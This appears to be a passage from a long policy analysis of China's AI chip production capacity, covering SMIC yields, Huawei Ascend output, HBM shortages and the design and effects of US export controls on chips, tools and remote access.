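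Each step can also ruin dies. If 30 extra steps each spoiled half a percent of the dies, only 86 percent would survive them (0.995³⁰). The steps take up machine time too, so a factory with a fixed number of DUV machines finishes fewer wafers. Both effects raise the cost of each working die:

cost per good die = cost per wafer / (dies per wafer × yield)

SemiWiki's *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year*, a press report copied to an industry forum, put the expected yield of SMIC's 5nm process at about 30 percent and its price at about 50 percent above TSMC's. If a wafer cost 1.5 times as much and the yield was 30 percent instead of 60, each good die would cost three times as much. The report is thinly sourced and doesn't give the die size, which strongly affects yield. If the 30 percent figure were for a phone chip of 137 square millimetres, the same process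 would yield about 3 percent on a die of 400 square millimetres.

The next processes will need even more steps. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC's N+4 could reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's 5nm process, but at least one more layer of wires would probably need quadruple patterning. They think each change is feasible alone, but that the changes together would make N+4 harder to develop than N+3. DUV can therefore produce a 5nm-class chip, though probably with fewer good dies from each wafer at first.

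### From wafers to computing power

A factory's monthly output of computing power is

wafers × dies per wafer × yield × FLOP/s per die

A 12-inch wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, but some of it is lost at the round edge. A standard approximation for a die of area *A* is

dies per wafer ≈ 70,700/*A* − 942/√(2*A*)

This gives 143 dies of 400 square millimetres, the size of the compute dies in Huawei's Ascend 950, or 65 dies of 800 square millimetres, roughly the size of Nvidia's Rubin dies. The table compares two lines that each process 20,000 wafers a month. The 7nm yield is derived from Epoch AI's assumption that SMIC achieves a 70 percent yield on a phone chip. The 3nm yield of 60 percent is illustrative, because TSMC does not publish its yield for Rubin.

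| | 7nm-class line (Ascend 950) | 3nm line (Rubin) |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers a month | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Dies per wafer | 143 | 65 |
| Yield | 35% | 60% |
| Good dies a month | 1.0 million | 0.78 million |
| 8-bit TFLOP/s per die | 500 | 8,750 |
| Total 8-bit exaFLOP/s a month | 500 | 6,800 |

The 7nm line makes more dies, but the 3nm line makes dies with almost 14 times as much total computing power. Speed per die accounts for nearly all of the difference. Nvidia's Rubin die is 17.5 times as fast as the 7nm die. Its better yield multiplies that advantage by 1.7, while its larger size divides it by 2.2. In 16-bit arithmetic, a Rubin die is only about eight times as fast, so the 3nm line would provide six times as much computing power.

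Dylan Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 55,000 3nm wafers, which can be used to check the table. A gigawatt can power 360,000 Rubin packages, which contain 720,000 compute dies. That works out to only 13 dies per wafer, against 39 in the table. His figure covers all the 3nm chips in the data centre, including any processors and networking chips made on that node, but this probably doesn't explain a threefold difference. The table may overstate how many dies TSMC gets from each wafer, or he may have been cautious and estimated too many wafers.

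By his figure, a 3nm wafer is equivalent to 4.6 wafers at 7nm instead of 14. Matching one gigawatt of Rubin in 8-bit arithmetic would then take 6.3 million Ascend 950s, or about 250,000 SMIC wafers. That is a year's output at Nikkei's estimate of national capacity, or four months' output at SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2026.

Yield is the most uncertain input for the Chinese line, because a small change for phone chips implies a large one for accelerators:

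| Yield of a phone die (137 mm²) | Yield of an Ascend 950 die (400 mm²) | Ascend 950s a year from 20,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 2.3 million |
| 70% | 35% | 6.0 million |
| 90% | 74% | 12.6 million |

These totals leave out packaging losses, which Epoch AI puts at a fifth for Huawei's earlier chips. They also leave out the dies that Huawei could save by switching off faulty cores. More importantly, they assume that SMIC makes only Ascends. Patel and colleagues say that accelerators get a fairly small share of SMIC's advanced wafers, since phone chips are smaller and have better yields. That share can therefore change the totals more than any technical input.

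### How many Ascends Huawei has made

Published figures for Huawei's output are hard to compare because some are for dies and others are for finished chips. A million dies could make a million single-die 910Bs or half a million two-die 910Cs. Some figures are also wrong. Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers a month could supply "millions of Ascend die per month", which is too high because 20,000 wafers hold only about 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, before subtracting defective ones.

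The lowest estimate came from Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary at the US Commerce Department, who told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). McGuire's *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives a median case and a deliberately generous one.

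| | Date of estimate | Ascends in 2025 | Ascends in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | June 2025 | 200,000 | – |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | about 300,000 without more foreign HBM |
| McGuire, median | December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high | December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The higher figures for 2025 fit IDC's count of 812,000 cards. McGuire cites SemiAnalysis as estimating 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but the firm's own analysis gives 805,000 for that year and, using only Chinese memory, 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* gives 750,000 for Huawei's newest chips in a single year. That figure matches the reported plan for the Ascend 950PR in 2026, so it probably excludes Huawei's other models.

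Such estimates have affected policy. The House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote to the Commerce Secretary about reports that the White House had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China partly because of Huawei's production capacity.

#### Dies from TSMC

Huawei's past output is a poor guide to how many chips SMIC can make, because TSMC made many of the dies. Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC's 7nm wafers through another company, Sophgo, despite the export controls. In their April 2025 CloudMatrix analysis, Patel and colleagues estimated that these wafers provided 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. They also wrote that every 910B and 910C that the American government, TechInsights and others had examined contained TSMC dies.

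Those dies could account for every Ascend chip Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. SemiAnalysis counts 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Together, these chips contain between 2.0 and 2.2 million dies. Even if Huawei lost a fifth of its dies in packaging, it would have needed fewer than 2.8 million. SMIC did make Ascend dies in those years, but the shipments alone don't prove that it made many good ones.

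In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months. The Ascend 950 depends much more on SMIC, so it is the first real test of Chinese production.

### Memory may run out before logic

SMIC appears to have passed the first part of that test. Epoch AI estimates that about 1.07 million of Huawei's 1.5 million Ascends in 2026 are 950s. At a yield of 35 percent, making those 950s takes about 3,600 wafers a month, less than a fifth of Nikkei's low estimate of capacity.

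HBM is much scarcer. Before American controls on it took full effect at the end of 2024, Chinese buyers stockpiled 13 million stacks. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and their enforcement. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million of them. Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026, and breaks down Huawei's output that year by the source of the memory:

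| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled HBM, plus some smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 240,000 of the chips, or 16 percent, use Chinese HBM. SMIC could make the compute dies for those with about 800 wafers a month. The smuggling figure is speculative because Epoch AI inferred it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

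Half of the total comes from Huawei's decision to build the 950PR with another kind of memory rather than HBM. Patel and colleagues had dismissed that memory as unsuitable for leading language models, and they expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026. Because of the 950PR, the number of chips nearly doubled instead, but the 950PRs are poorly suited to training models or generating answers.

Chinese HBM comes mainly from CXMT, China's largest memory maker. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was using 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and forecasts 30,000 for the end of 2026, 55,000 for 2027 and 100,000 for 2028. HBM is harder to make than ordinary DRAM because the factory has to etch vertical connections through each die and stack the dies without ruining any.

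CXMT has plenty of customers for simpler products. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), seven times as much as a year earlier. The company credited new capacity and high prices during a worldwide DRAM shortage. Those prices make it expensive for CXMT to move wafers to HBM, although the government may insist that it do so. CXMT's technology is also improving. It began mass production of its fifth generation of DRAM in September, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

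Patel and colleagues argue that memory is the bottleneck, citing trade talks in 2025 in which Chinese officials asked the US to relax its controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or on access to TSMC. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all its logic dies.

#### The case that logic is the constraint

Liang and Li (2026) disagree in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, which calls SMIC's capacity a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. This is plausible if capacity and yield are both at the low end of the estimates.

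Suppose SMIC can process 20,000 wafers a month and gets a yield of 50 percent on phone chips, and therefore 13 percent on the dies for the 950. Huawei's 950s would then take about 9,400 wafers a month. Huawei also sells tens of millions of phones a year, and processors for 30 million of them would take another 10,900 wafers a month. Those two products would leave no capacity for the other chipmakers.

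With SemiAnalysis's capacity figure and Epoch AI's yield figure, the same products would take less than a fifth of the line. Huawei could also make fewer phone chips, since rivals such as Xiaomi can still have theirs made at TSMC. HBM therefore probably limits Huawei more than wafers do, but a smaller company with less influence at SMIC may well be unable to get wafers.

### A tenth of American output, or less

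Huang's "millions" is roughly right as a running total of the chips Huawei has shipped, though a chip count is a poor measure of computing power. SemiAnalysis counts 1.3 million Ascends shipped in 2024 and 2025 combined, and Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would bring the total to 2.8 million.

To compare computing power, Epoch AI converts each chip into H100-equivalents, usually by dividing its 8-bit speed by the H100's. Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 come to 880,000 H100-equivalents, and Nvidia's 5.9 million come to 23 million. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4 percent as much computing power. At the edges of the uncertainty range, that share is at most 6 percent.

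Analysts who support export controls reach similar or lower figures. In McGuire's generous case, Huawei's output is 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. In the median case, it falls from under 3 percent to 1 percent. Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, cited estimates for 2026 by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Huawei's total is equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s, or 1 to 2 percent of the U.S. total of 6.89 million. The U.S. total includes American designers other than Nvidia, which lowers Huawei's share.

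Dwarkesh Patel's figure of a tenth was for China as a whole. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80 percent of China's domestic AI computing power, so the national total would be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. That is just under 5 percent of Nvidia's output alone, so Patel's figure was too high.

At the national scale, China's older-node chips therefore fall short of replacing cutting-edge ones by a factor of at least 20. All of Huawei's 2026 chips, connected into one system and running at 21 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, could still complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about a month. Half of those chips have slow memory, and nobody would devote a country's whole supply to one model. Even so, China makes enough chips for some very large training runs, though far too few to serve the resulting models to as many users, or run as many experiments, as American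 companies can.

#### The outlook to 2030

The gap will probably widen once the stockpile is gone. With Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI estimates, Huawei's output would stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. It divides the gap into two factors:

| | Nvidia's lead in usable HBM | Nvidia's lead in computing power per GB | Total lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73× | 2.7× | about 200× |
| 2028 | 11× | 9× | about 100× |

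CXMT's expansion would remove most of the memory shortage by 2028, but Nvidia's chips would do far more arithmetic with each gigabyte. The older node then becomes a larger part of the problem. Huawei could also pair more logic with each gigabyte, but that would require more wafers from SMIC, and logic could then become the bottleneck.

Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, with 1.4 percent of Nvidia's total in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2028. Bandwidth matters more for generating answers than for training models.

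More memory would let Huawei make more chips, but still far fewer than Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach 11 percent of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Chinese companies process 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, only 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

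### Chinese lithography machines

China's longer-term prospects depend on whether it can make its own chipmaking tools. As of early 2026, all of its 7nm and 14nm capacity used ASML's DUV machines, according to Dylan Patel. Chinese factories have expanded because they could import some models and had stockpiled others before new rules took effect. Patel and colleagues note that one model still allowed into China, the NXT:1980, can make 7nm-class chips.

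Several Chinese companies are trying to replace foreign tools. Shanghai-based SMEE is the leading domestic maker of lithography machines, and SiCarrier, a toolmaker created by Huawei, has raised $2.8 billion. Dylan Patel expects China to have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030. He guessed that the country might build about 100 a year by then, compared with the hundreds that ASML makes now, but called any such figure "a shot in the dark". Some Chinese machines still depend on Japanese parts.

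He expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030 as well, but not to make them in quantity. ASML had EUV working in some form in the early 2010s and needed another five to seven years to make it reliable enough for mass production. Epoch AI expects China's own advanced lithography machines to arrive only after 2030, which would keep SMIC at 5nm-class density or below until then.

### The shortage of EUV machines elsewhere

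Companies that can buy EUV machines face a limit too. A 3nm wafer goes through about 70 masks, and 20 of them use EUV. The 55,000 wafers for a gigawatt of Rubin therefore need 1.1 million EUV exposures, and the memory and other chips bring the total to about 2 million. Dylan Patel says that one machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time:

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 exposures a year

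Making the chips for a gigawatt thus takes about three and a half machines running for a year. ASML makes about 70 machines a year and may reach slightly more than 100 by 2030, when Patel expects about 700 to be in use worldwide. If all of them were used for AI chips, they could produce enough for 200 gigawatts a year. He considers the supply of machines the main limit on AI computing from about 2028, because ASML and its thousands of suppliers cannot expand quickly.

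Dwarkesh Patel suggested reviving old 7nm lines in response to this limit. He assumed a round figure of 150,000 wafers a month for TSMC's 7nm capacity. Those lines could make 45 million such chips a year at the output per wafer calculated above for the Ascend 950. That is about 23 million H100-equivalents, as much as Nvidia's entire output in 2026. TSMC would probably get better yields than SMIC, but the chips would need enormous amounts of memory, which is already scarce everywhere. Dylan Patel thought the lines could be revived if demand became extreme, but he considered it unlikely.

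If 7nm chips became valuable enough to justify their higher power use, TSMC's customers could also have them made, probably in larger numbers than SMIC's customers could. This weakens the case for China catching up through older nodes.

#### Short and long timelines

Dylan Patel thinks China could eventually overtake the West in chip production, but only if AI develops slowly. If it develops quickly, AI companies earn enough from their models to keep buying more chips. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have about ten gigawatts each by the end of 2027, and said China had not built anything on that scale. In that case, Chinese manufacturers would still be learning to make HBM and 5nm-class chips while American companies were already using much larger supplies.

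In the slow case, the enormous American investment in data centres earns disappointing returns and growth slows. This gives China time to develop its own machines, train engineers and build many factories. Dwarkesh Patel summed this up by saying that America wins if timelines are short and China wins if they are long. Dylan Patel broadly agreed, but added that the fast case requires only that revenue keep growing quickly, not human-level AI. He declined to forecast production as far out as 2035 because it is too uncertain.

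## What this means for export controls on frontier AI compute

Export controls could have a large effect even if all four of Huang's premises are true. The premises describe what China can build on older nodes. The effect of the controls is the difference between that and what China would have if its companies could buy Nvidia's newest chips, send their own designs to TSMC and import as much HBM as they could afford. To conclude that controls do little, Huang also has to assume that this extra computing power would not matter much. His argument for this is that China has already passed the threshold at which its critics' fears would apply.

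The fourth premise, about production, is currently false, partly because the controls restrict Huawei's supply of HBM and confine the company to 7nm-class factories.

### Five things under control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export control rules. Its "foreign direct product" rules cover many goods that foreign companies make with American equipment or software. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added to those rules. The controls cover five things, and each control can be circumvented in some way.

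| Under control | What becomes harder | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Finished accelerators | Buying newer chips | Weaker chips, licensed H200s, smuggling |
| Chipmaking tools | Building newer factories, and more of them | Multi-patterning on DUV machines, Chinese tools |
| HBM | Making chips that train models and write answers well | Stockpiles, smuggling, CXMT, slower memory |
| Foundry services | Having TSMC make Chinese designs | SMIC, front companies |
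| Remote access | Renting newer chips abroad | Smaller rentals, unlinked data centres |

Controls on finished accelerators are the reason Chinese companies need substitutes. They guarantee customers for Huawei and don't hinder substitution. Controls on tools, HBM and foundries limit the supply of substitutes, so they are the most relevant to Huang's fourth premise. Tool controls also work on a longer timescale than chip controls, because a factory can use a lithography machine for many years. Each machine kept out of China prevents years of chip production, but machines already there keep producing.

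The timing of export controls matters because buyers can stockpile before enforcement begins. BIS rejected requests for longer notice periods in its October 2023 chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. It wrote that a six-month delay to the first controls would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire tools and stockpile parts. The HBM controls a year later left only a month before enforcement, which was long enough for Chinese buyers to build up much of the stockpile that Huawei has relied on since.

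Foundry controls depend on what the foundry knows about the chip. Since 2023, a company headquartered in China that designs a controlled chip with American software has needed a licence to send the design files to a foundry. But according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, foundries can't calculate a chip's performance from those files, so they mostly trust the customer. BIS told them to investigate any chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. That would cover an A100, which has 54 billion, but not a chip with just under 50 billion.

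Huawei got past these checks by buying through Sophgo. BIS tightened them in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Foundries must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless BIS has approved or authorised its designer, or the foundry can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule leaves foundries fewer ways to show otherwise, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

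### How the chip rules measure performance

BIS decides which accelerators need a licence mainly by two numbers. Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much arithmetic a chip can do:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per value

The operations are dense ones, without the gain from skipping zeros, and a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two. If a chip supports several number formats, the one with the highest score counts. Performance density divides that score by the chip's area:

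performance density = TPP / area of logic dies in mm²

The area includes only dies with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors, which foundries typically use at 16nm and below. It includes caches on those dies but not separate stacks of memory.

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second on a die of about 830 square millimetres:

TPP = 312 × 16 = 4,992

performance density = 4,992 / 830 ≈ 6.0

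CSET gives these thresholds for data-centre chips:

| Requirement | TPP and performance density |
|---|---|
| Full licence | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more |
| Notice to BIS before export to China | TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 with density of 1.6 to 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 3.2 to 5.92 |
| Neither | Everything else |

The A100, Nvidia's best 7nm chip of 2020, is just over both thresholds above which a chip needs a full licence, so the rules treat it as too powerful to sell freely in China.

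TPP multiplies speed by the number of bits, which usefully keeps the score the same when a designer halves the bits and doubles the speed. The conservative redesign of the A100 would reach 624 TFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic or about 1,250 in 4-bit, and either gives a TPP of roughly 5,000, like the original. The score therefore excludes this gain from smaller number formats, the largest source of design gains in Dally's breakdowns. It does rise if halving the bits more than doubles the speed. Rubin scores 64,000 on its 16-bit rating but 140,000 on its 8-bit one.

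TPP leaves out memory and the links between chips. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* calculates a TPP of 5,280 for the RTX 4090, a gaming card, higher than the A100's. Because TPP has this gap, BIS puts gaming chips under lighter rules. The first version of the controls, in 2022, also had a criterion for the speed of a chip's links. Nvidia designed chips for China with slower links, and BIS dropped the criterion a year later because those chips were still nearly as good for training.

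### What an older-node design scores

In practice, a large older-node design benefits only slightly from the density measure, even though the measure is meant to separate newer, more efficient chips from older ones. The table uses the companies' ratings and counts only compute dies.

| | Node | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 7nm | 4,992 | 830 | 6.0 |
| Ascend 910C | 7nm-class | 12,480 | 1,330 | 9.4 |
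| Ascend 950 | 7nm-class | 8,000 | 800 | 10 |
| Rubin | 3nm | 140,000 or more | about 1,600 | 88 or more |

Huawei's chips have about a ninth of Rubin's density or less, but all four need a full licence because any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs one, whatever its size. Low density can help a chip avoid the requirements only below that threshold. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 avoids both requirements if its density is below 3.2, which means using at least 750 square millimetres of silicon (2,400/3.2). A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 needs at least 3,000 square millimetres to avoid them, or four dies close to the reticle limit.

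Joining dies in one package doesn't avoid the limits, because the rule adds up their TPP. A 7nm die of 800 square millimetres with a TPP of 2,300 has a density of 2.9 and needs no licence when sold alone. Two in one package have a TPP of 4,600 at the same density, and the seller has to notify BIS. Three have a TPP of 6,900 and need a full licence. Stacking the dies makes no difference, since the rule counts the area of every logic die and not the footprint. Adding cheap silicon from a very old node doesn't lower the density either, because planar dies don't count. The rule adds up separate chips on one circuit board in the same way.

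It applies only up to the board, however. A buyer may still use system substitution, connecting any number of uncontrolled boards through a network, though the thresholds make this expensive. Matching the TPP of one Rubin package would take about 58 chips that each score just under 2,400, before any loss from communication.

None of this limits what Huawei may sell inside China. The two measures matter to Chinese designers when they want a foreign foundry to make their chips.

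### The terms for selling the H200

Until 2026, BIS would normally refuse a licence to sell a chip like the H100 or H200 in China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,840 and bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, but the B200 exceeds both limits, at 36,000 and 8,000 GB/s. The bandwidth limit fills one of the gaps in TPP, since a chip with modest processing power and fast memory can still generate answers quickly.

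The seller has to meet several conditions:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared.
- Exports to China and Macau stay within 50 percent of the computing power that the same product has provided to American customers.
- No American order suffers a delay, and no foundry capacity moves away from chips for American users.
- An independent American laboratory tests a sample of every shipment in the United States.
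- The buyer keeps military users out, including users who connect remotely, and the seller gives BIS a list of remote customers from China and seven other places.

The first two conditions rule out a chip made specially for China, because exports are capped at half of American sales and such a chip would have none. The third could be hard to meet honestly, since the H200 is made on the same 4nm-class process as Blackwell. BIS expected the rule to bring about 100 more applications a year, but it only has to review them and can still refuse them all.

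Even so, the volumes could be large. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could apply to send 500,000 to China. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100 and better memory. Those 500,000 chips would add 57 percent to the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026. One American licensing decision could therefore matter more to Chinese buyers than a year of progress at SMIC.

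### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies have also had a legal way to use chips they could not import. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent a Chinese company the chips that Nvidia could not ship to it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

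On 16 November 2026, BIS issued a rule to restrict this, and it took effect three days later. The rule applies to the chips, not the rental. A company needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre abroad, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that operate as a single unit count as one. Centres that already provide that much have 90 days to get a licence. Most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the customer is American.

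The threshold equals about 760 H200s. A single Vera Rubin rack scores between 10 and 14 million, depending on which Nvidia rating is used. At 21 percent utilisation, 760 H200s would take about 21 months to match the training run for Meituan's LongCat-2.0 and about a century to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore blocks frontier training in any one place. It is weaker against inference, because separate copies of a model don't have to exchange data. A Chinese company could rent a rack's worth of chips at each of many unconnected data centres and serve its users from all of them.

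Enforcement has been uneven. The Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) links the rule to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had acted late against Megaspeed, and President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary might have held back to protect relations with China. BIS (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The rule is open to public comment until January 2027 and could still change.

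Congress may go further. The House has passed a bill to bring remote access under the export laws. Senate bills would let Congress review licences for advanced chips, have the Commerce Department track chips after sale, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking tools. The November rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system and controlled some models' weights as well as chips.

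### Four things the controls might do

"Controls work" can mean that China never reaches a given capability, reaches it later, runs fewer copies of its models, or pays more.

The evidence suggests that export controls don't set a fixed limit on the size of Chinese training runs. Meituan trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model on Chinese chips, and all the chips Huawei produces in 2026 could in principle complete a far larger run in about a month. If American labs keep increasing the size of their training runs, Chinese labs may never catch up, but the controls would be delaying their larger runs rather than preventing them.

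In late 2026, the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, though it is hard to say how much of that delay comes from the controls. If the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, a developer with a quarter of the leader's computing power would reach each size of run a year late, and one with a twentieth would be about 2.2 years late (log 20 / log 4). China's domestic output is under a twentieth of Nvidia's, so if nothing else mattered, the gap would be more than two years.

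Chinese laboratories can narrow the gap with American ones by concentrating their chips on one model, and many have also used American hardware. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, reports that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on Nvidia chips, mostly H800s and H20s, which Nvidia sold legally. Nvidia had nearly seven months to sell the H800 before the US government blocked it. Today's gap therefore reflects years of leaky controls and is weak evidence of what strict ones would do.

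Better algorithms also let a developer get the same result with less computing, and Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that a shortage of chips had made Chinese researchers very good at devising such algorithms. Distillation, which trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, gives a developer some of the stronger model's ability without funding the research behind it. Both methods shrink the measured gap, but chips still matter because testing new algorithms takes computing power and distillation requires someone else to build the stronger model first.

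Export controls probably have their largest effect on how many copies of a model a country can run. Better software can help a company train one good model, but the number of chips needed to serve it grows with the number of users. IFP estimates that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if it exported no AI chips and nobody smuggled any. If it allowed sales of the B30A, a Blackwell chip proposed for the Chinese market, the ratio would fall below four. IFP favours tight controls, and the second figure assumes very large sales, but it is hard to dispute that such sales would shrink the American lead. Roughly the same ratio would apply to the number of users, automated workers or research experiments that each country could support.

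Chinese developers' statements fit this. Like MiniMax's founder, DeepSeek's founder and the leaders of Alibaba's Qwen team have complained of too little computing power, according to Patel. They have some reason to blame a shortage rather than poor research, but they are also spending heavily on whatever chips they can get, which suggests the complaints are sincere.

Higher prices matter least, because subsidies can cover them but can't buy chips that haven't been made. Chinese buyers already pay more for a CloudMatrix than they would for GB200 racks of the same speed. IFP estimates that a B30A cluster would cost only about 20 percent more than one with Nvidia's B300, and notes that the Chinese state could easily cover the difference.

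### The case that controls backfire

Huang's best argument is about the long run and doesn't depend on any claim about 7nm chips. As Nvidia lost its share of the Chinese market, Huawei prospered and several other Chinese chip companies went public. Huang thinks the controls gave these companies customers, money and a reason to write their own software. He estimates that about half of the world's AI developers are in China, and says they publish more open models than anyone else. If they start to design those models for Huawei's chips, the models will run best on Chinese hardware, including for people who download them in India, Africa and the Middle East. He compares this to telecommunications equipment, where he says American policy drove American companies out of the world market.

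He also sees a middle option in which American laboratories would get Nvidia's newest chips first and in the largest numbers, while China bought older ones. To reduce the danger from AI itself, he wants American and Chinese researchers to agree on what not to use it for.

This argument predates Huang's interview. In 2023, a member of Congress relayed a constituent's warning that Chinese products would fill the gap left by American ones, and BIS replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls. Some of what Huang feared has since started to happen. DeepSeek now serves its models on Ascend chips, and Huawei rents out its newest accelerators abroad.

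Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* that Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 and finance chief Colette Kress stepped in. Associated Press notes that he had faced scrutiny over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. That may weaken his influence in Washington, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is right.

### The case that every chip counts

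Dwarkesh Patel's reply focused on the next few years, with the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Because an American company got there first, he said, it could hold the model back for about a month while other American companies repaired their systems. With more computing power, a Chinese laboratory might have been first. On this view, a lead of a few months matters a great deal, and so does anything that lengthens it, because defenders can use the time to make repairs.

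He also doubted that selling chips creates lasting loyalty. Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years, yet Chinese companies still came to dominate electric cars and smartphones there. American laboratories already run their models on several companies' accelerators, so Chinese laboratories could buy from Nvidia now and switch to Huawei later. Huang answered that computing platforms are much harder to leave than car brands, citing the long life of the x86 and Arm processor families. Both men have a point, since large laboratories can afford to rewrite their software but most other users can't.

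Much of the dispute is about whether Nvidia's chips would replace Huawei's or add to them. If Huawei could make more chips whenever it found more buyers, each Nvidia sale would replace a Huawei sale and leave China's total supply about the same. Patel questioned this view, asking why Huawei would exactly replace whatever Nvidia didn't ship. The production evidence supports his doubt for now, because Huawei sells what it can make, and HBM and yield limit its output. Imports would therefore mostly add to China's supply. By the 2030s, if CXMT and SMIC expand as planned, Nvidia's sales might displace Chinese ones.

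### Other combinations

A third position keeps the controls on tools and relaxes those on chips. American policy moved in this direction in January 2026, when BIS opened a route for H200 sales to China but kept the limits on chipmaking machines. The reasoning is that an imported chip wears out or becomes obsolete within years, whereas an imported machine can make new chips for much longer. Selling chips also earns money for American research and deprives Huawei of some revenue. The weakness is again supply, because Beijing wants its own chip industry whatever Nvidia sells and can sustain it with subsidies and orders from state companies. If so, China would get both the imported chips and its own factories.

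Supporters of controlling both accelerators and the tools and HBM needed to make them, including IFP and several analysts who have testified or written on Huawei's output, argue that each kind of control makes the other more effective. Tool and HBM controls keep Chinese production low, which makes every imported accelerator more valuable, so they see little sense in restricting tools and HBM while selling accelerators. Controlling both would probably preserve the largest American lead in the short run. It also gives China the strongest reason to build the whole supply chain itself, and if AI develops slowly, as in Dylan Patel's long scenario, China would have time to finish.

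Chinese opinion on the controls divides roughly by profession. People who make chips, such as Huawei's Xu and Wei Shaojun of the semiconductor association, emphasize ways around the controls, but they have products to sell or an industry to promote. People who train models talk more about shortages. The most useful evidence may be China's request for looser HBM controls in the 2025 trade talks, since a government that thought those controls had little effect would have had little reason to use bargaining power on them.

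### Can Huang hold both claims?

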